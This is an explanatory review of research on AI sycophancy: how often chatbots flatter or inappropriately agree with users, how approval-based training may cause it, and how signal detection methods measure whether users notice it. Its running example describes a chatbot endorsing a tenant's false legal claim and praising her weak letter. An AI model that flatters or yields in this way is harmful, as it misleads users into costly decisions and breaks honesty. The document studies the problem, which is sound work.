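# Who Notices Flattery from AI Systems, and What Noticing Does to Trust

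## Machine flattery, noticing it, and trust that fits

AI sycophancy, or machine flattery, is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts or the merits warrant. The term comes from research on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have mostly studied the models, for example how often they give up a correct answer when a user objects, or which stage of training makes them do it. They have done less work on the people who read the replies.

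Those people do sometimes notice. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that the chatbot raved about any idea they put to it, including plainly harmful ones (Губайловский, 2026, in the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). But this flattery was extremely crude, and only users who were annoyed by it complained. Their complaints don't show how many other users noticed nothing odd, or how many noticed and kept taking the advice.

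### What counts as flattery

Suppose a tenant called Ruth asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her landlord. She writes that the law lets her stop paying rent once a repair is a week late, which is false where she lives. She adds that she stopped paying two months ago and has not told her flatmate, who signed the same lease. She pastes the letter she plans to send, three angry pages that don't say when she first reported the leak. The chatbot replies that she has the law right, that withholding the rent was a brave way to stand up for herself, and that the letter is powerful and lacks only the date of her first report.

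In its replies to Ruth, the AI system has agreed with a false claim, endorsed conduct that may lead to her flatmate losing the flat, and praised a poor piece of writing. It has also given her one good piece of advice, about the date.

Researchers classify flattery in different ways. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, separate flattery about facts, judgements and feelings; the last would include a reply assuring Ruth that anyone in her place would be just as furious. Users' ability to notice flattery depends less on its type than on whether they can check it. Ruth could look up the rent law in a few minutes, but she couldn't look up whether she was brave. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use "social sycophancy" to mean affirming the user's actions, perspective and self-image, and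 point out that it can take the form of disagreement. If a user confesses to doing something wrong and the reply says they did what was right for them, the reply both contradicts and flatters them.

A model can also offer either praise or agreement without the other, as *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) explains. A user who watches only for compliments will therefore miss the flat "yes, that's correct" that did Ruth the most harm.

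If Ruth had been right about the law, the model would have been right to agree with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, meaning that a model backs what users assert, want or think of themselves when it should have corrected them, added a caveat or kept to its position. One form it lists is leaving out a relevant concern, which the reply to Ruth also does by never mentioning the flatmate. A reply can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by sympathising with Ruth about the leak while still telling her to pay the rent. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots in long conversations, scores how well a model sticks to the facts separately from how well it acknowledges the user's feelings.

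To notice flattery, the user has to compare the chatbot's reply with the one a candid adviser would have given. This is hard, since people often ask a chatbot because they don't know what such an adviser would say.

### How common it is

The best-known figure comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 3,027 everyday advice questions, humans endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time. The charts show each model's distance from that baseline, which suggests that the gap is in percentage points and would put the models at about 87% on those questions. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from people the forum had voted in the wrong. The models sided with the poster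 in 51% of them. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Those models are old by now. Newer ones have the problem too, though the available numbers measure something else. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user press each of eight models over five messages. Under an ordinary prompt, the models failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations, with GPT-6 Astra near the bottom of that range and Gemini 3.8 Flash at the top. These are not everyday rates, because the team designed the scenarios to provoke yielding and, where it could, kept versions that had already made another model fail. Of the failures the team cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a user who judges a chatbot by its opening answer may see nothing wrong.

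Sources differ on whether AI sycophancy is increasing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots models by release date and finds that all of them are sycophantic, with an upward drift since 2024 too small to distinguish from chance. Губайловский describes a Stanford project that reran the original prompts for 50 well-known model behaviours on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically vanished, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. Neither result gives users reason to expect the flattery to go away by itself soon.

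### Where it comes from

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on human approval. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, agreement raises the score and the chatbot learns to agree more.

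*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when this drift occurs. In the paper's idealised model of the training, agreement with users' false beliefs increases exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring replies that the chatbot could already produce. For light training, this means that agreement increases when replies that agree score higher on average than replies that correct. The drift is very small if the chatbot almost never endorsed the false belief before the training.

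OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode fits this account. According to Губайловский, the company conceded that it had relied too heavily on users' momentary likes and dislikes. The evidence from open models, whose intermediate versions anyone can inspect, fits less well. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three such models after every stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it, and the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that every model deferred to claims in the question before it had any training as an assistant. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent at that point but appeared in every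 later version. Raters also favor agreement less strongly than the account requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred reply was only modestly more validating, often in cases where the user deserved validation.

Approval training can produce flattery, but it is probably not the only cause. The stage-by-stage studies used small models, and nobody has published the same tracing for the big commercial ones. Personal information also adds to the effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot with a stored profile of Ruth may therefore flatter her more than it would a stranger.

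### From the reply to what the user does

Five things stand between a flattering reply and sensible behaviour.

1. The reply has to contain cues, such as praise out of proportion to the work or silence about an obvious objection.
2. The user has to notice, which here means judging that this reply, or the system in general, is flattering them or agreeing too readily.
3. The user attributes the flattery to some motive or cause.
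4. The user's trust in the system changes.
5. The user's reliance on it changes.

Real people surely skip steps or take them out of order. The sequence is still useful because a failure at any step has much the same visible result, a user who follows bad advice, but the remedy depends on which step failed.

The sentence about the law gives Ruth almost no cue, because a confident falsehood and a confident truth look alike to someone who doesn't know the answer. The praise for her letter does give her one, but she may be too pleased to notice it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

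Now suppose Ruth does notice the flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary definitions of human flattery, which repeatedly mention insincerity and the advantage the flatterer hopes to gain. Ruth may look for such a motive, find none in a chatbot, and relax. Or she may put the compliments down to programmed good manners. Both conclusions mislead her. Du and colleagues stress that machine flattery involves no human kind of scheming and emerges from training data, optimisation and design. These also shape the content of the system's answers. If the system were only being polite, Ruth could ignore the compliments and believe the rest, including the part about the rent. But if training has tilted it towards agreement, the legal answer is suspect for the same reason as the compliments.

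Even if she gets the explanation right, she may still go wrong. She may trust the chatbot as much as before because it has been useful in the past. Or she may trust it less but still feel encouraged and post the letter, in which case awareness would not have protected her. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and their ratings of the computer, even when they recognised the praise as insincere or inaccurate.

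### Trust, reliance and the fit between them

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output. The two usually move together, but Ruth can distrust the chatbot and still send the letter because the deadline is tonight, or trust it completely but lose her nerve and not send it. An experimenter who asks only about trust will miss her reliance in the first case, and one who records only behaviour will mistake her lost nerve for distrust in the second. The questionnaire that Cheng and colleagues used also separates belief in a system's capability from belief in its integrity, and someone who has noticed flattery might reasonably still think the system capable while doubting its integrity.

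Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable the system is. The idea is central to research on trust in automation, which developed around machines rather than conversation. Both too much trust and too little are failures of calibration, and chatbots make it easy to trust a less reliable system more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different standing instructions. Under repeated challenges on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement answered correctly 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and a version told to flatter heavily 9%. Participants then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version as less trustworthy than the ordinary one, while their ratings of the heavy flatterer and the ordinary version did not differ significantly.

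Those participants' reaction was understandable, since they never saw the factual test and a chat about the four-day working week gave them little chance to learn how accurate the assistant was. The accurate version's manner may also have counted against it, because participants found it less respectful. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritise accuracy, all eight failed more often to acknowledge the user's feelings, and the increase was significant in five. Candid advice tends to come with coldness, and people seem to hold the coldness against the adviser.

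A single level of trust does not suit a system that is reliable about some things and flattering about others. Ruth would do better with calibrated scepticism, which means discounting the replies that flattery has made uninformative while still using the informative ones. A compliment is informative only if the chatbot would have withheld it from a worse letter. If it calls every letter powerful, the word is no evidence of whether hers is good or bad. The remark about the missing date is informative because the chatbot would not have made it about a letter that gave the date. With calibrated scepticism, Ruth would ignore the praise, add the date, and check the law with a tenants' association before withholding another month's rent.

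She might instead decide that the chatbot is a flatterer, close the window and send the letter as it is, without the date. This is disuse, which means rejecting or ignoring a system even where it would help. Disuse can look like healthy scepticism, and researchers who count any fall in trust as a success will count it as a success too.

Who notices flattery from AI systems and how noticing affects trust are separate questions. Those who notice may include people who enjoy effortful thinking (psychologists call this need for cognition), people with sensory-processing sensitivity, who pick up subtle stimuli and tire of strong ones, and people who know how AI systems work and fail. Noticing may lead users to become sceptical to the right degree or to stop relying on the system, or they may still be swayed by the flattery. Few experiments have tested these traits directly in people using chatbots,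 so part of the answer has to come from older research on how people respond to flattery from one another and when they trust machines.

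## How noticing is measured

Suppose a researcher shows two people, A and B, the same chatbot replies, half flattering and half candid, and asks them to flag the flattering ones. Both flag 80% of the flattering replies, but A also flags 20% of the candid ones, while B flags 60%. B catches as much flattery as A largely by flagging most replies of either kind, so counting only the flattering replies they catch would wrongly rate them as equally good at noticing.

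"Noticed the flattery" could describe both A and B, but they differ in a way that matters for trust. A reply that A flags has an 80% chance of being flattering, compared with only 57% for one that B flags. If B discounted every flagged reply, B would discount most of the candid advice along with the flattery.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. The theory assumes that each reply leaves the reader with an impression of how flattering it is. Flattering replies leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the reader flags whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the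 averages. A flagged flattering reply counts as a hit and a flagged candid reply as a false alarm. Then:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. For B, z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ falls to 0.59 and c to −0.55. A negative c means that the reader is suspicious and has a low threshold for flagging replies. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell the two kinds of reply apart, however many they flag.

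It helps to add a third reader, C, who flags half of the flattering replies and almost none of the candid ones.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 57% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 91% |

C distinguishes the two kinds of reply almost as well as A does but needs more evidence before objecting, so C ranks last if you count only catches.

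To compute these numbers, a researcher needs each participant to judge enough candid replies and enough flattering ones. Someone also has to decide which replies are flattering, which is hard when the question has no established correct answer, such as whether Ruth was brave to withhold her rent.

### Checks, single ratings and interviews

Most experiments with flattering chatbots measure how the chatbots came across to participants as a group. Researchers who set one chatbot to flatter and another not to usually run a manipulation check, which means asking participants for their impressions of the chatbot to make sure the instruction worked. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes such a check alongside a computer analysis of how often sycophantic behaviours appeared in the replies. Because a manipulation check compares group averages,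 it can show that the chatbots seemed different overall, but not which participants saw the difference.

Some of these experiments could have measured noticing better with one more question. In one of the studies in that paper, each participant tried a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, and then said which they preferred. If the researchers had also asked which one flattered most, even a participant who suspected all three would have had to pick one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made ten decisions each, with no chatbot, an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. After each decision made with a chatbot, they rated the chat for usefulness and enjoyment and said whether they would use the same chatbot again. They rated the more sycophantic version lower. They may have noticed the flattery, or they may just have found its arguments weak,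 since it dwelt even more than the ordinary version on points that favoured what they already meant to do.

Ratings of objectivity are a more direct measure of noticing, but a low rating can also reflect a general distrust of chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot, and some of them first saw a label disclosing that it was sycophantic. The label lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. Because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, we can't tell whether the label helped them notice the flattery or would have lowered their ratings of a candid chatbot just as much.

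Cheng and colleagues checked participants' written reflections on the chat for mentions of objectivity. About 7% of the reflections on the flattering chatbot mentioned it, against 8% for the other chatbot, which is not a significant difference. This doesn't establish that people can't tell the two apart, because the measure is coarse: more than nine in ten participants wrote nothing about objectivity. Also, in the team's live-chat study, the "non-sycophantic" chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so a participant who didn't call it more objective was not obviously making a mistake.

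Interviews can pick up what a rating misses, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with chatbots that differed in sycophancy, and interviewers then asked them about differences between the chatbots. Twelve had noticed none. Some of the rest attributed the differences to the task or to how they had phrased their prompts, and those who did comment on the chatbots' traits alluded to sycophancy only indirectly. Yet when the interviewers asked about real chatbots being overly agreeable, 12 of the 24 told similar stories of a chatbot that gave inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them. Open questions miss people who sensed something but had no word for it. Once a pointed question supplies the word, some people remember incidents they had not thought of as flattery at the time.

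Internet forum posts about AI flattery come from people who noticed it, or believed they had. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from Reddit users who caught ChatGPT flattering them, for example by asking about things they already knew or by comparing its answers with those of other models. Researchers can use these accounts to learn how people detect flattery, but not to estimate how many people miss it.

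### The Social Sycophancy Scale

A questionnaire with several items is more reliable than a single rating, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is the most careful attempt to build one. Its developers wrote 30 items based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, then asked three groups, 877 people in all, to read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. They used the first group's ratings to weed out items, and dropped those about sincerity and naturalness because they related inconsistently to the rest. This is surprising, since the dictionary definitions emphasize insincerity, but perhaps readers don't think of a chatbot as sincere or insincere.

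Eight items remained, in three factors (clusters of items that people tend to answer alike). The table gives the gap between the chatbots in the second study, and the correlations in the second and third studies. "Liking" means social attraction, measured with items such as whether the chatbot could be a friend.

| Factor | What readers judged | Gap between chatbots (d) | Correlation with trust | Correlation with liking |
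|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | It supported the user's viewpoint; it did not disagree; it did not question assumptions | 2.17 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Obsequiousness | It flattered excessively; it seemed eager to please; it put getting into the user's good graces first | 1.85 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.20, −0.27 |
| Excitement | It was enthusiastic about the conversation; it seemed excited to engage | 0.46 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 |

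Readers who found a chatbot fawning trusted and liked it less, while those who found it enthusiastic trusted and liked it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to either trust or liking, which is worrying because agreement misled Ruth about the rent. Overall scores on the scale barely correlated with trust (−0.08 in the second study and −0.11 in the third) because fawning and enthusiasm were related to trust in opposite ways. These correlations are between each reader's answers to different questions, so a reader who distrusted the chatbot for some other reason may have called it fawning as a result.

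In the second and third studies, each reader saw a conversation with a chatbot instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The flattering chatbot's overall score was higher by 2.32 standard deviations in the second study and 1.57 in the third. If the scores follow bell curves, about 88% of the readers of flattering conversations in the second study would give scores above the midpoint between the two averages, compared with 12% of the other readers. In the third study, the figures would be 78% and 22%.

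That result isn't evidence that users notice flattery, though it looks like excellent detection. The readers were judging other people's conversations, and an onlooker may well notice flattery that the person being flattered misses. They also had an easy task, because telling a chatbot that agrees from one that argues takes little sensitivity to flattery. A harder and more relevant test would compare the flatterer with a chatbot that agrees when the user is right.

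Each reader rated only one conversation, so the figure of 2.32 is also not a d′ for any one person, although the arithmetic is similar. If someone gave a chatbot 4.5 out of 5, that one rating isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot was sycophantic or the reader was suspicious.

### Five levels of validation

Some support is welcome, and measuring flattery only as present or absent hides this. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) therefore ranks replies from critical through neutral, affirmative and sycophantic to hyper-sycophantic. A critical reply to Ruth would question whether she should have stopped paying. An affirmative one would acknowledge, within limits, that a week with a leak is miserable. A hyper-sycophantic one would glorify her stand against the landlord.

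The two researchers had a language model write replies at each level to invented conflicts at work and in private life, and 1,003 people rated them. Six items measured perceived sycophancy, such as whether the praise felt exaggerated and whether the assistant seemed to take sides just to please. Ratings of sycophancy rose with the level, most steeply between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell for sycophantic ones. Warmth mostly peaked at the affirmative level, except in conflicts over personal relationships, where it rose again for the most effusive replies.

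One especially apt item of the six asks whether the assistant would have agreed even if the person had clearly been in the wrong. Someone who can answer that correctly knows whether the agreement is any evidence that they were right. Another item asks only whether the reply matched the person's point of view, and an honest reply to someone who is right will score high on that. The ladder has the same weakness because it ranks replies by how strongly they validate the user, regardless of whether the user deserves it. If Ruth had been right about the law and written a superb letter, a strongly approving reply would still have counted as sycophantic.

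The raters also answered questions about "my perspective", even though the quarrel was made up. They saw replies from different levels of the ladder, which makes excessive flattery easier to notice than it would be for someone who only talks to one chatbot. So the fall in trust at the top of the ladder may be smaller in ordinary use.

Both teams also tried language models as raters. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, three models rated the flattering and challenging chatbots more than four standard deviations apart, a much larger gap than in the human ratings. In Yu and Rau's test, four models reproduced the order of the five levels but differed from people in how strictly they scored. Model ratings could help identify which replies in an experiment are flattering, but they can't replace human ratings in studies of who notices flattery.

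### Scores for individual people

Testing whether a trait is associated with noticing flattery ideally requires a d′ for each participant. No chatbot study seems to have published individual d′ scores for flattery, but two have collected data that come close.

Yu and Rau's statistics imply that every participant rated ten replies, presumably two from each level. If the top two levels count as flattering, each person would have rated four flattering replies and six others. Someone with the raw data could calculate a rough sensitivity score from these ratings, though it would describe how people judge invented scenarios.

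The other candidate, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), studied people in live conversation. It had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Of the chatbot's 28 replies, 10 followed a script for some kind of manipulation, such as favouring a brand or introducing a topic the user had not raised. Two of the ten used flattery, complimenting the participant's taste or instincts before making a suggestion. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative. Four in five flagged none of the ten, and only 4% of the flattering replies were flagged. The other 96% may not all have gone unnoticed. Most participants had not been told beforehand what counts as manipulation, and people busy choosing a hotel may not bother to report a compliment. In signal detection terms, the low rate may reflect a high threshold for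 flagging.

The team's flagging rate covers only the scripted manipulations, so it is a hit rate. Because people could also flag the 18 neutral replies, the logs should contain false alarms too, and d′ can in principle be computed. But two flattering replies are far too few for a meaningful d′. The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers apply a correction. The one in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, adds half a flag to each count and one reply to each total. With this correction, a participant who never flags anything has a hit rate of 0.5/3, or 17%, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/19, or 2.6%, and a d′ of 0.97, which is higher than B's.

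Even ten replies of each kind would not be enough to tell A from B. The gap between their d′ scores would be about 1.2 times its standard error (the amount by which chance typically shifts it), so chance could easily explain the gap. With fifty replies of each kind, the gap would be 2.8 times its standard error. A study of hundreds of people can use fewer replies per person because the errors partly average out, but noisy scores will still make any link with a trait look weaker than it is.

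In a simpler design, a researcher shows people two replies side by side, one flattering and one candid, and asks which is which. General suspicion does not help people choose between them. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses this approach for a related problem, telling human answers from AI ones, and there the bias measure c reflects only a tendency to choose one position in the pair. In one of its tasks, people who used chatbots more often had higher sensitivity, while in others use made no difference. Researchers could do the same analysis for flattery, though users at home seldom get a candid reply to compare with.

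### Lessons from lie detection

Researchers studying lie detection faced this problem earlier. Judging lies, like judging flattery, means deciding whether to take words at face value, and psychologists long looked for people with a gift for it. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) combined 247 samples, totaling 12,704 judges, who decided without special aids whether strangers were telling the truth. The best judges scored no higher than chance alone would predict for the top scorers in a group that size. After a correction for measurement error, the judges' ability to detect lies varied by a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, but they did differ in how readily they believed people.

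*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, a later analysis of more than 45,000 judgements, found the same split. Differences between judges explained 12% of the variance in whether people called a message a lie or the truth and 46% of the variance in their confidence, but less than 0.01% of the variance in whether they were right. Accuracy depended much more on the particular message.

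If flattery works the same way, studies looking for traits that help people detect it will mostly find traits that make people suspicious. The data from Poonsiriwong and colleagues are compatible with that. Participants who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more of the manipulative replies (r = 0.19), and those who trusted AI less reported more manipulation afterwards (r = −0.33). Either better detection or a lower threshold for reporting manipulation would produce both correlations. Participants also completed the trust questionnaire and the misinformation test after the chat, so the chat may have affected their answers.

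However, there are reasons to expect accuracy to vary more with flattery than with lies. Nearly everyone detects lies barely better than chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo put average accuracy at 54%, where guessing gives 50%, which leaves little room for people to differ. Readers of other people's chats did much better than guessing. Knowledge also matters more with flattery. A tenant who knows the rent law will see at once that the chatbot has simply gone along with Ruth, while the judges in lie-detection studies usually have only a stranger's words and manner to go on. And a user can test a chatbot, but not a liar, by describing the same quarrel from the landlord's side in a new conversation, for example.

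Some people may therefore notice flattery more accurately than others because of what they know and whether they check, more than because of any general ability. This is a guess until someone measures d′ in people whom a chatbot is actually flattering. If a study finds that a trait predicts more flags or lower ratings of objectivity but didn't count false alarms, it is safer to assume that the trait predicts suspicion rather than accuracy.

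## What gives machine flattery away

In the lie-detection studies, accuracy depended far more on the message than on the judge. So it makes sense to examine the cues in a chatbot's replies before asking who notices flattery. A cue is useful only if it is more common in flattering replies than in candid ones and the user can see it. Few cues meet both conditions. Praise is easy to see but also appears in candid replies. Agreement with both sides of a quarrel is a clear sign of flattery, but users normally can't see it because each side reads only its own conversation.

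### Four cues

When the chatbot calls Ruth's letter powerful, she knows she has received a compliment, but she can't tell from one reply whether it has anything to do with the letter. Naveed and Fain had a model comment on the same poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user. When the user said they really liked the piece, the ordinary version of the model gave more positive feedback than it did without the remark in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. When the user said they really disliked it, the figure was 2%. Someone who submits a piece once sees only one of these responses and can't compare them.

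A pleasant manner is also too common to be much of a warning. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 452 people talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some of the chatbots had instructions to hold one of these positions. Nearly all the conversations contained sycophancy, which the team defined broadly enough to include softening a disagreement until it was barely noticeable. The chatbots with a fixed position still moved people's opinions towards it, and sycophancy was unrelated to the size of the shift. A user may therefore think a warm chatbot is giving in when it is arguing against their view.

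To notice the chatbot shifting its stance towards hers, Ruth needs to see at least two replies and remember the first. The chatbot might at first doubt that she can withhold the rent, then call her reading of the law reasonable once she objects. The shift can also be slow. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, describes models that soften a correct assessment over several turns without ever clearly reversing it. Not every shift is flattery, since a candid adviser also changes position in response to a good argument. One definition in the review counts a shift as sycophantic only if it goes further than a rational agent would go on the same evidence. Ruth would have to consider whether she had given the chatbot a reason to change its answer or had only repeated herself.

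Missing criticism is even harder to notice. Ruth needs only the single reply about her rent, but she won't see that it leaves out her flatmate unless she thinks of the flatmate herself. A lack of criticism is also weak evidence of flattery when chatbots rarely criticise anyone. In the first study behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, chatbots that had not been told to flatter disagreed with users so seldom that the researchers had to drop the two questions about disagreement from the analysis.

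Even specialists don't agree that this kind of omission is flattery. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts which behaviours they would call sycophantic. The experts broadly agreed that bending to a user's opinions is sycophantic, whether it is done openly or through selective framing. When the behaviour concerned the user as a person, they reliably recognised only open forms such as unwarranted praise, and not softened feedback or avoided criticism. The experts were defining sycophancy rather than trying to detect it, but users are still unlikely to report something as flattery when specialists hesitate to call it that.

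Contradiction is the most telling of the four cues. If the chatbot agrees that Ruth may withhold her rent, then agrees that she may not after she changes her mind, she can see that one answer must be wrong without knowing any law. Chatbots also contradict themselves by mistake, so the sign of flattery is that each answer follows the user's latest opinion. But people seldom argue both sides of their own quarrel. Naveed and Fain gave their model 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. The ordinary version cleared both parties of blame in 25% of the pairs. Each of those parties would have read only a supportive reply and seen no contradiction.

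Praise and agreement are also separable inside the models. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers increased or reduced one without changing the other. A developer who gets complaints about gushing could therefore remove the compliments and leave the agreement, which would remove the cue that users notice most easily.

### Agreement with and without compliments

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested the effect of a chatbot's agreement with and without compliments. For about six minutes on average, 224 Americans discussed autonomous vehicles with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Sun and Wang instructed all four to open with a balanced overview and ask for the participant's opinion. They then instructed two to argue only for the participant's side and two to continue giving both pros and cons. One chatbot in each pair also praised the participant, with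 phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while the other kept a professional tone without compliments.

Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on three items: whether its responses felt artificial, whether its messages seemed insincere, and whether it was pretending something just to please its users. The last item is close to a direct question about flattery. A high score means the participant rejected these descriptions. The table also shows the share of participants whose original opinion of the vehicles stayed the same or grew stronger.

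| Tone | Stance | Authenticity (1–7) | Opinion held or hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising | Shifts towards the user | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Praising | Steady | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral | Shifts towards the user | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral | Steady | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Shifting its stance made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also paid compliments, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but start to see two together as a strategy. They then draw on their persuasion knowledge, which is their beliefs about how others try to win them over.

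The written comments fit this explanation. Of the participants whose chatbot both praised them and shifted, 26 complained that it was too agreeable, which is nearly half if the four groups were of equal size. One compared it to a "yes man". In ten comments, the complaint was instead that the chatbot agreed with everything and added nothing, so some people do notice missing criticism.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern in the table suggests. The interaction between tone and stance has a partial eta squared of .02, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings that the other factors leave unexplained. Sun and Wang chose their minimum sample size to detect an interaction about three times as large. They also don't report separate tests for the praise and neutral conditions. Going by their figures, the drop under praise is about 1.7 standard errors and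 the rise under a neutral tone about 1.3, both below the usual significance threshold of roughly 2. The study therefore provides some evidence that compliments change how people react to a chatbot's shifting stance, but much less that a shifting stance makes a neutral chatbot seem more authentic.

It is also unclear how much of the praise participants noticed. They rated the praising chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81, a much smaller gap than in the pretest (5.22 against 4.52). The paper reports the smaller gap as statistically significant (F = 6.39), but the means and standard errors printed beside it imply an F of about 1, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

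The scale may be part of the problem. It averages six adjectives, including "polite" and "friendly", and a professional chatbot can be both. The two tones also differed in other ways. The neutral chatbots were more formal, and the sample phrases for the praising ones included "You're absolutely right!", so even the steady chatbot that paid compliments expressed some agreement before it gave the other side.

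Averaged over both tones, the chatbots that gave way scored about 3.8 for authenticity and the steady ones about 3.9, which is no real difference. The neutral, steady chatbot, the plainest of the four, scored only 0.16 higher than the one that praised and gave way, so participants were not judging authenticity by candour.

Participants noticed some of the shifting. When asked whether the chatbot's opinions had moved to match their own, they gave the shifting chatbots 4.58 out of 7 and the steady ones 4.01. A news item on the study, the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), reports that the shifts became much less noticeable without the compliments. The published figures can't show this because they average over the two tones. Some participants with the neutral, shifting chatbot clearly did notice, but two explained the agreement in ways that gave them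 no reason for doubt. A 26-year-old man wrote that the bot seemed to be agreeing with him, but he attributed this to his own "good points" and not to its programming. Another thought it perfectly fine for an AI to adjust to a user with valid arguments.

The effect on trust is less clear. Sun and Wang conclude that praise combined with a shifting stance lowers trust, but they infer this from a statistical model in which authenticity ratings predict trust, and they don't report average trust ratings for the four chatbots. Their analysis also found that participants were less irritated by chatbots that shifted to agree with them, and that compliments gave participants a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56 out of 7). Lower irritation and a stronger sense of human contact were both associated with higher trust on at least some of the measures. A user who finds a chatbot insincere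 could therefore still trust it more than a blunt one.

### What users take as neutral

Both neutral-toned chatbots were instructed to avoid praise, but participants still found them fairly warm. It is unclear what users compare a chatbot with when they judge whether it is flattering them. If they compare it with the chatbots they already know, and those agree too readily, they will not recognize ordinary flattery.

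Naveed and Fain's study is the best evidence on what gives machine flattery away. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, the default with no added instructions, a mild flatterer that affirmed the user before gently raising any concern, and a heavy flatterer. They first ran all four through existing tests of sycophancy.

| Persona | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
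|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Default | 78% | 50% | 25% |
| Mild flatterer | 94% | 59% | 41% |
| Heavy flatterer | 94% | 72% | 63% |

On validation and framing, the default is closer to the mild flatterer than to the accuracy-first persona, but on the paired conflicts it stays near the candid end.

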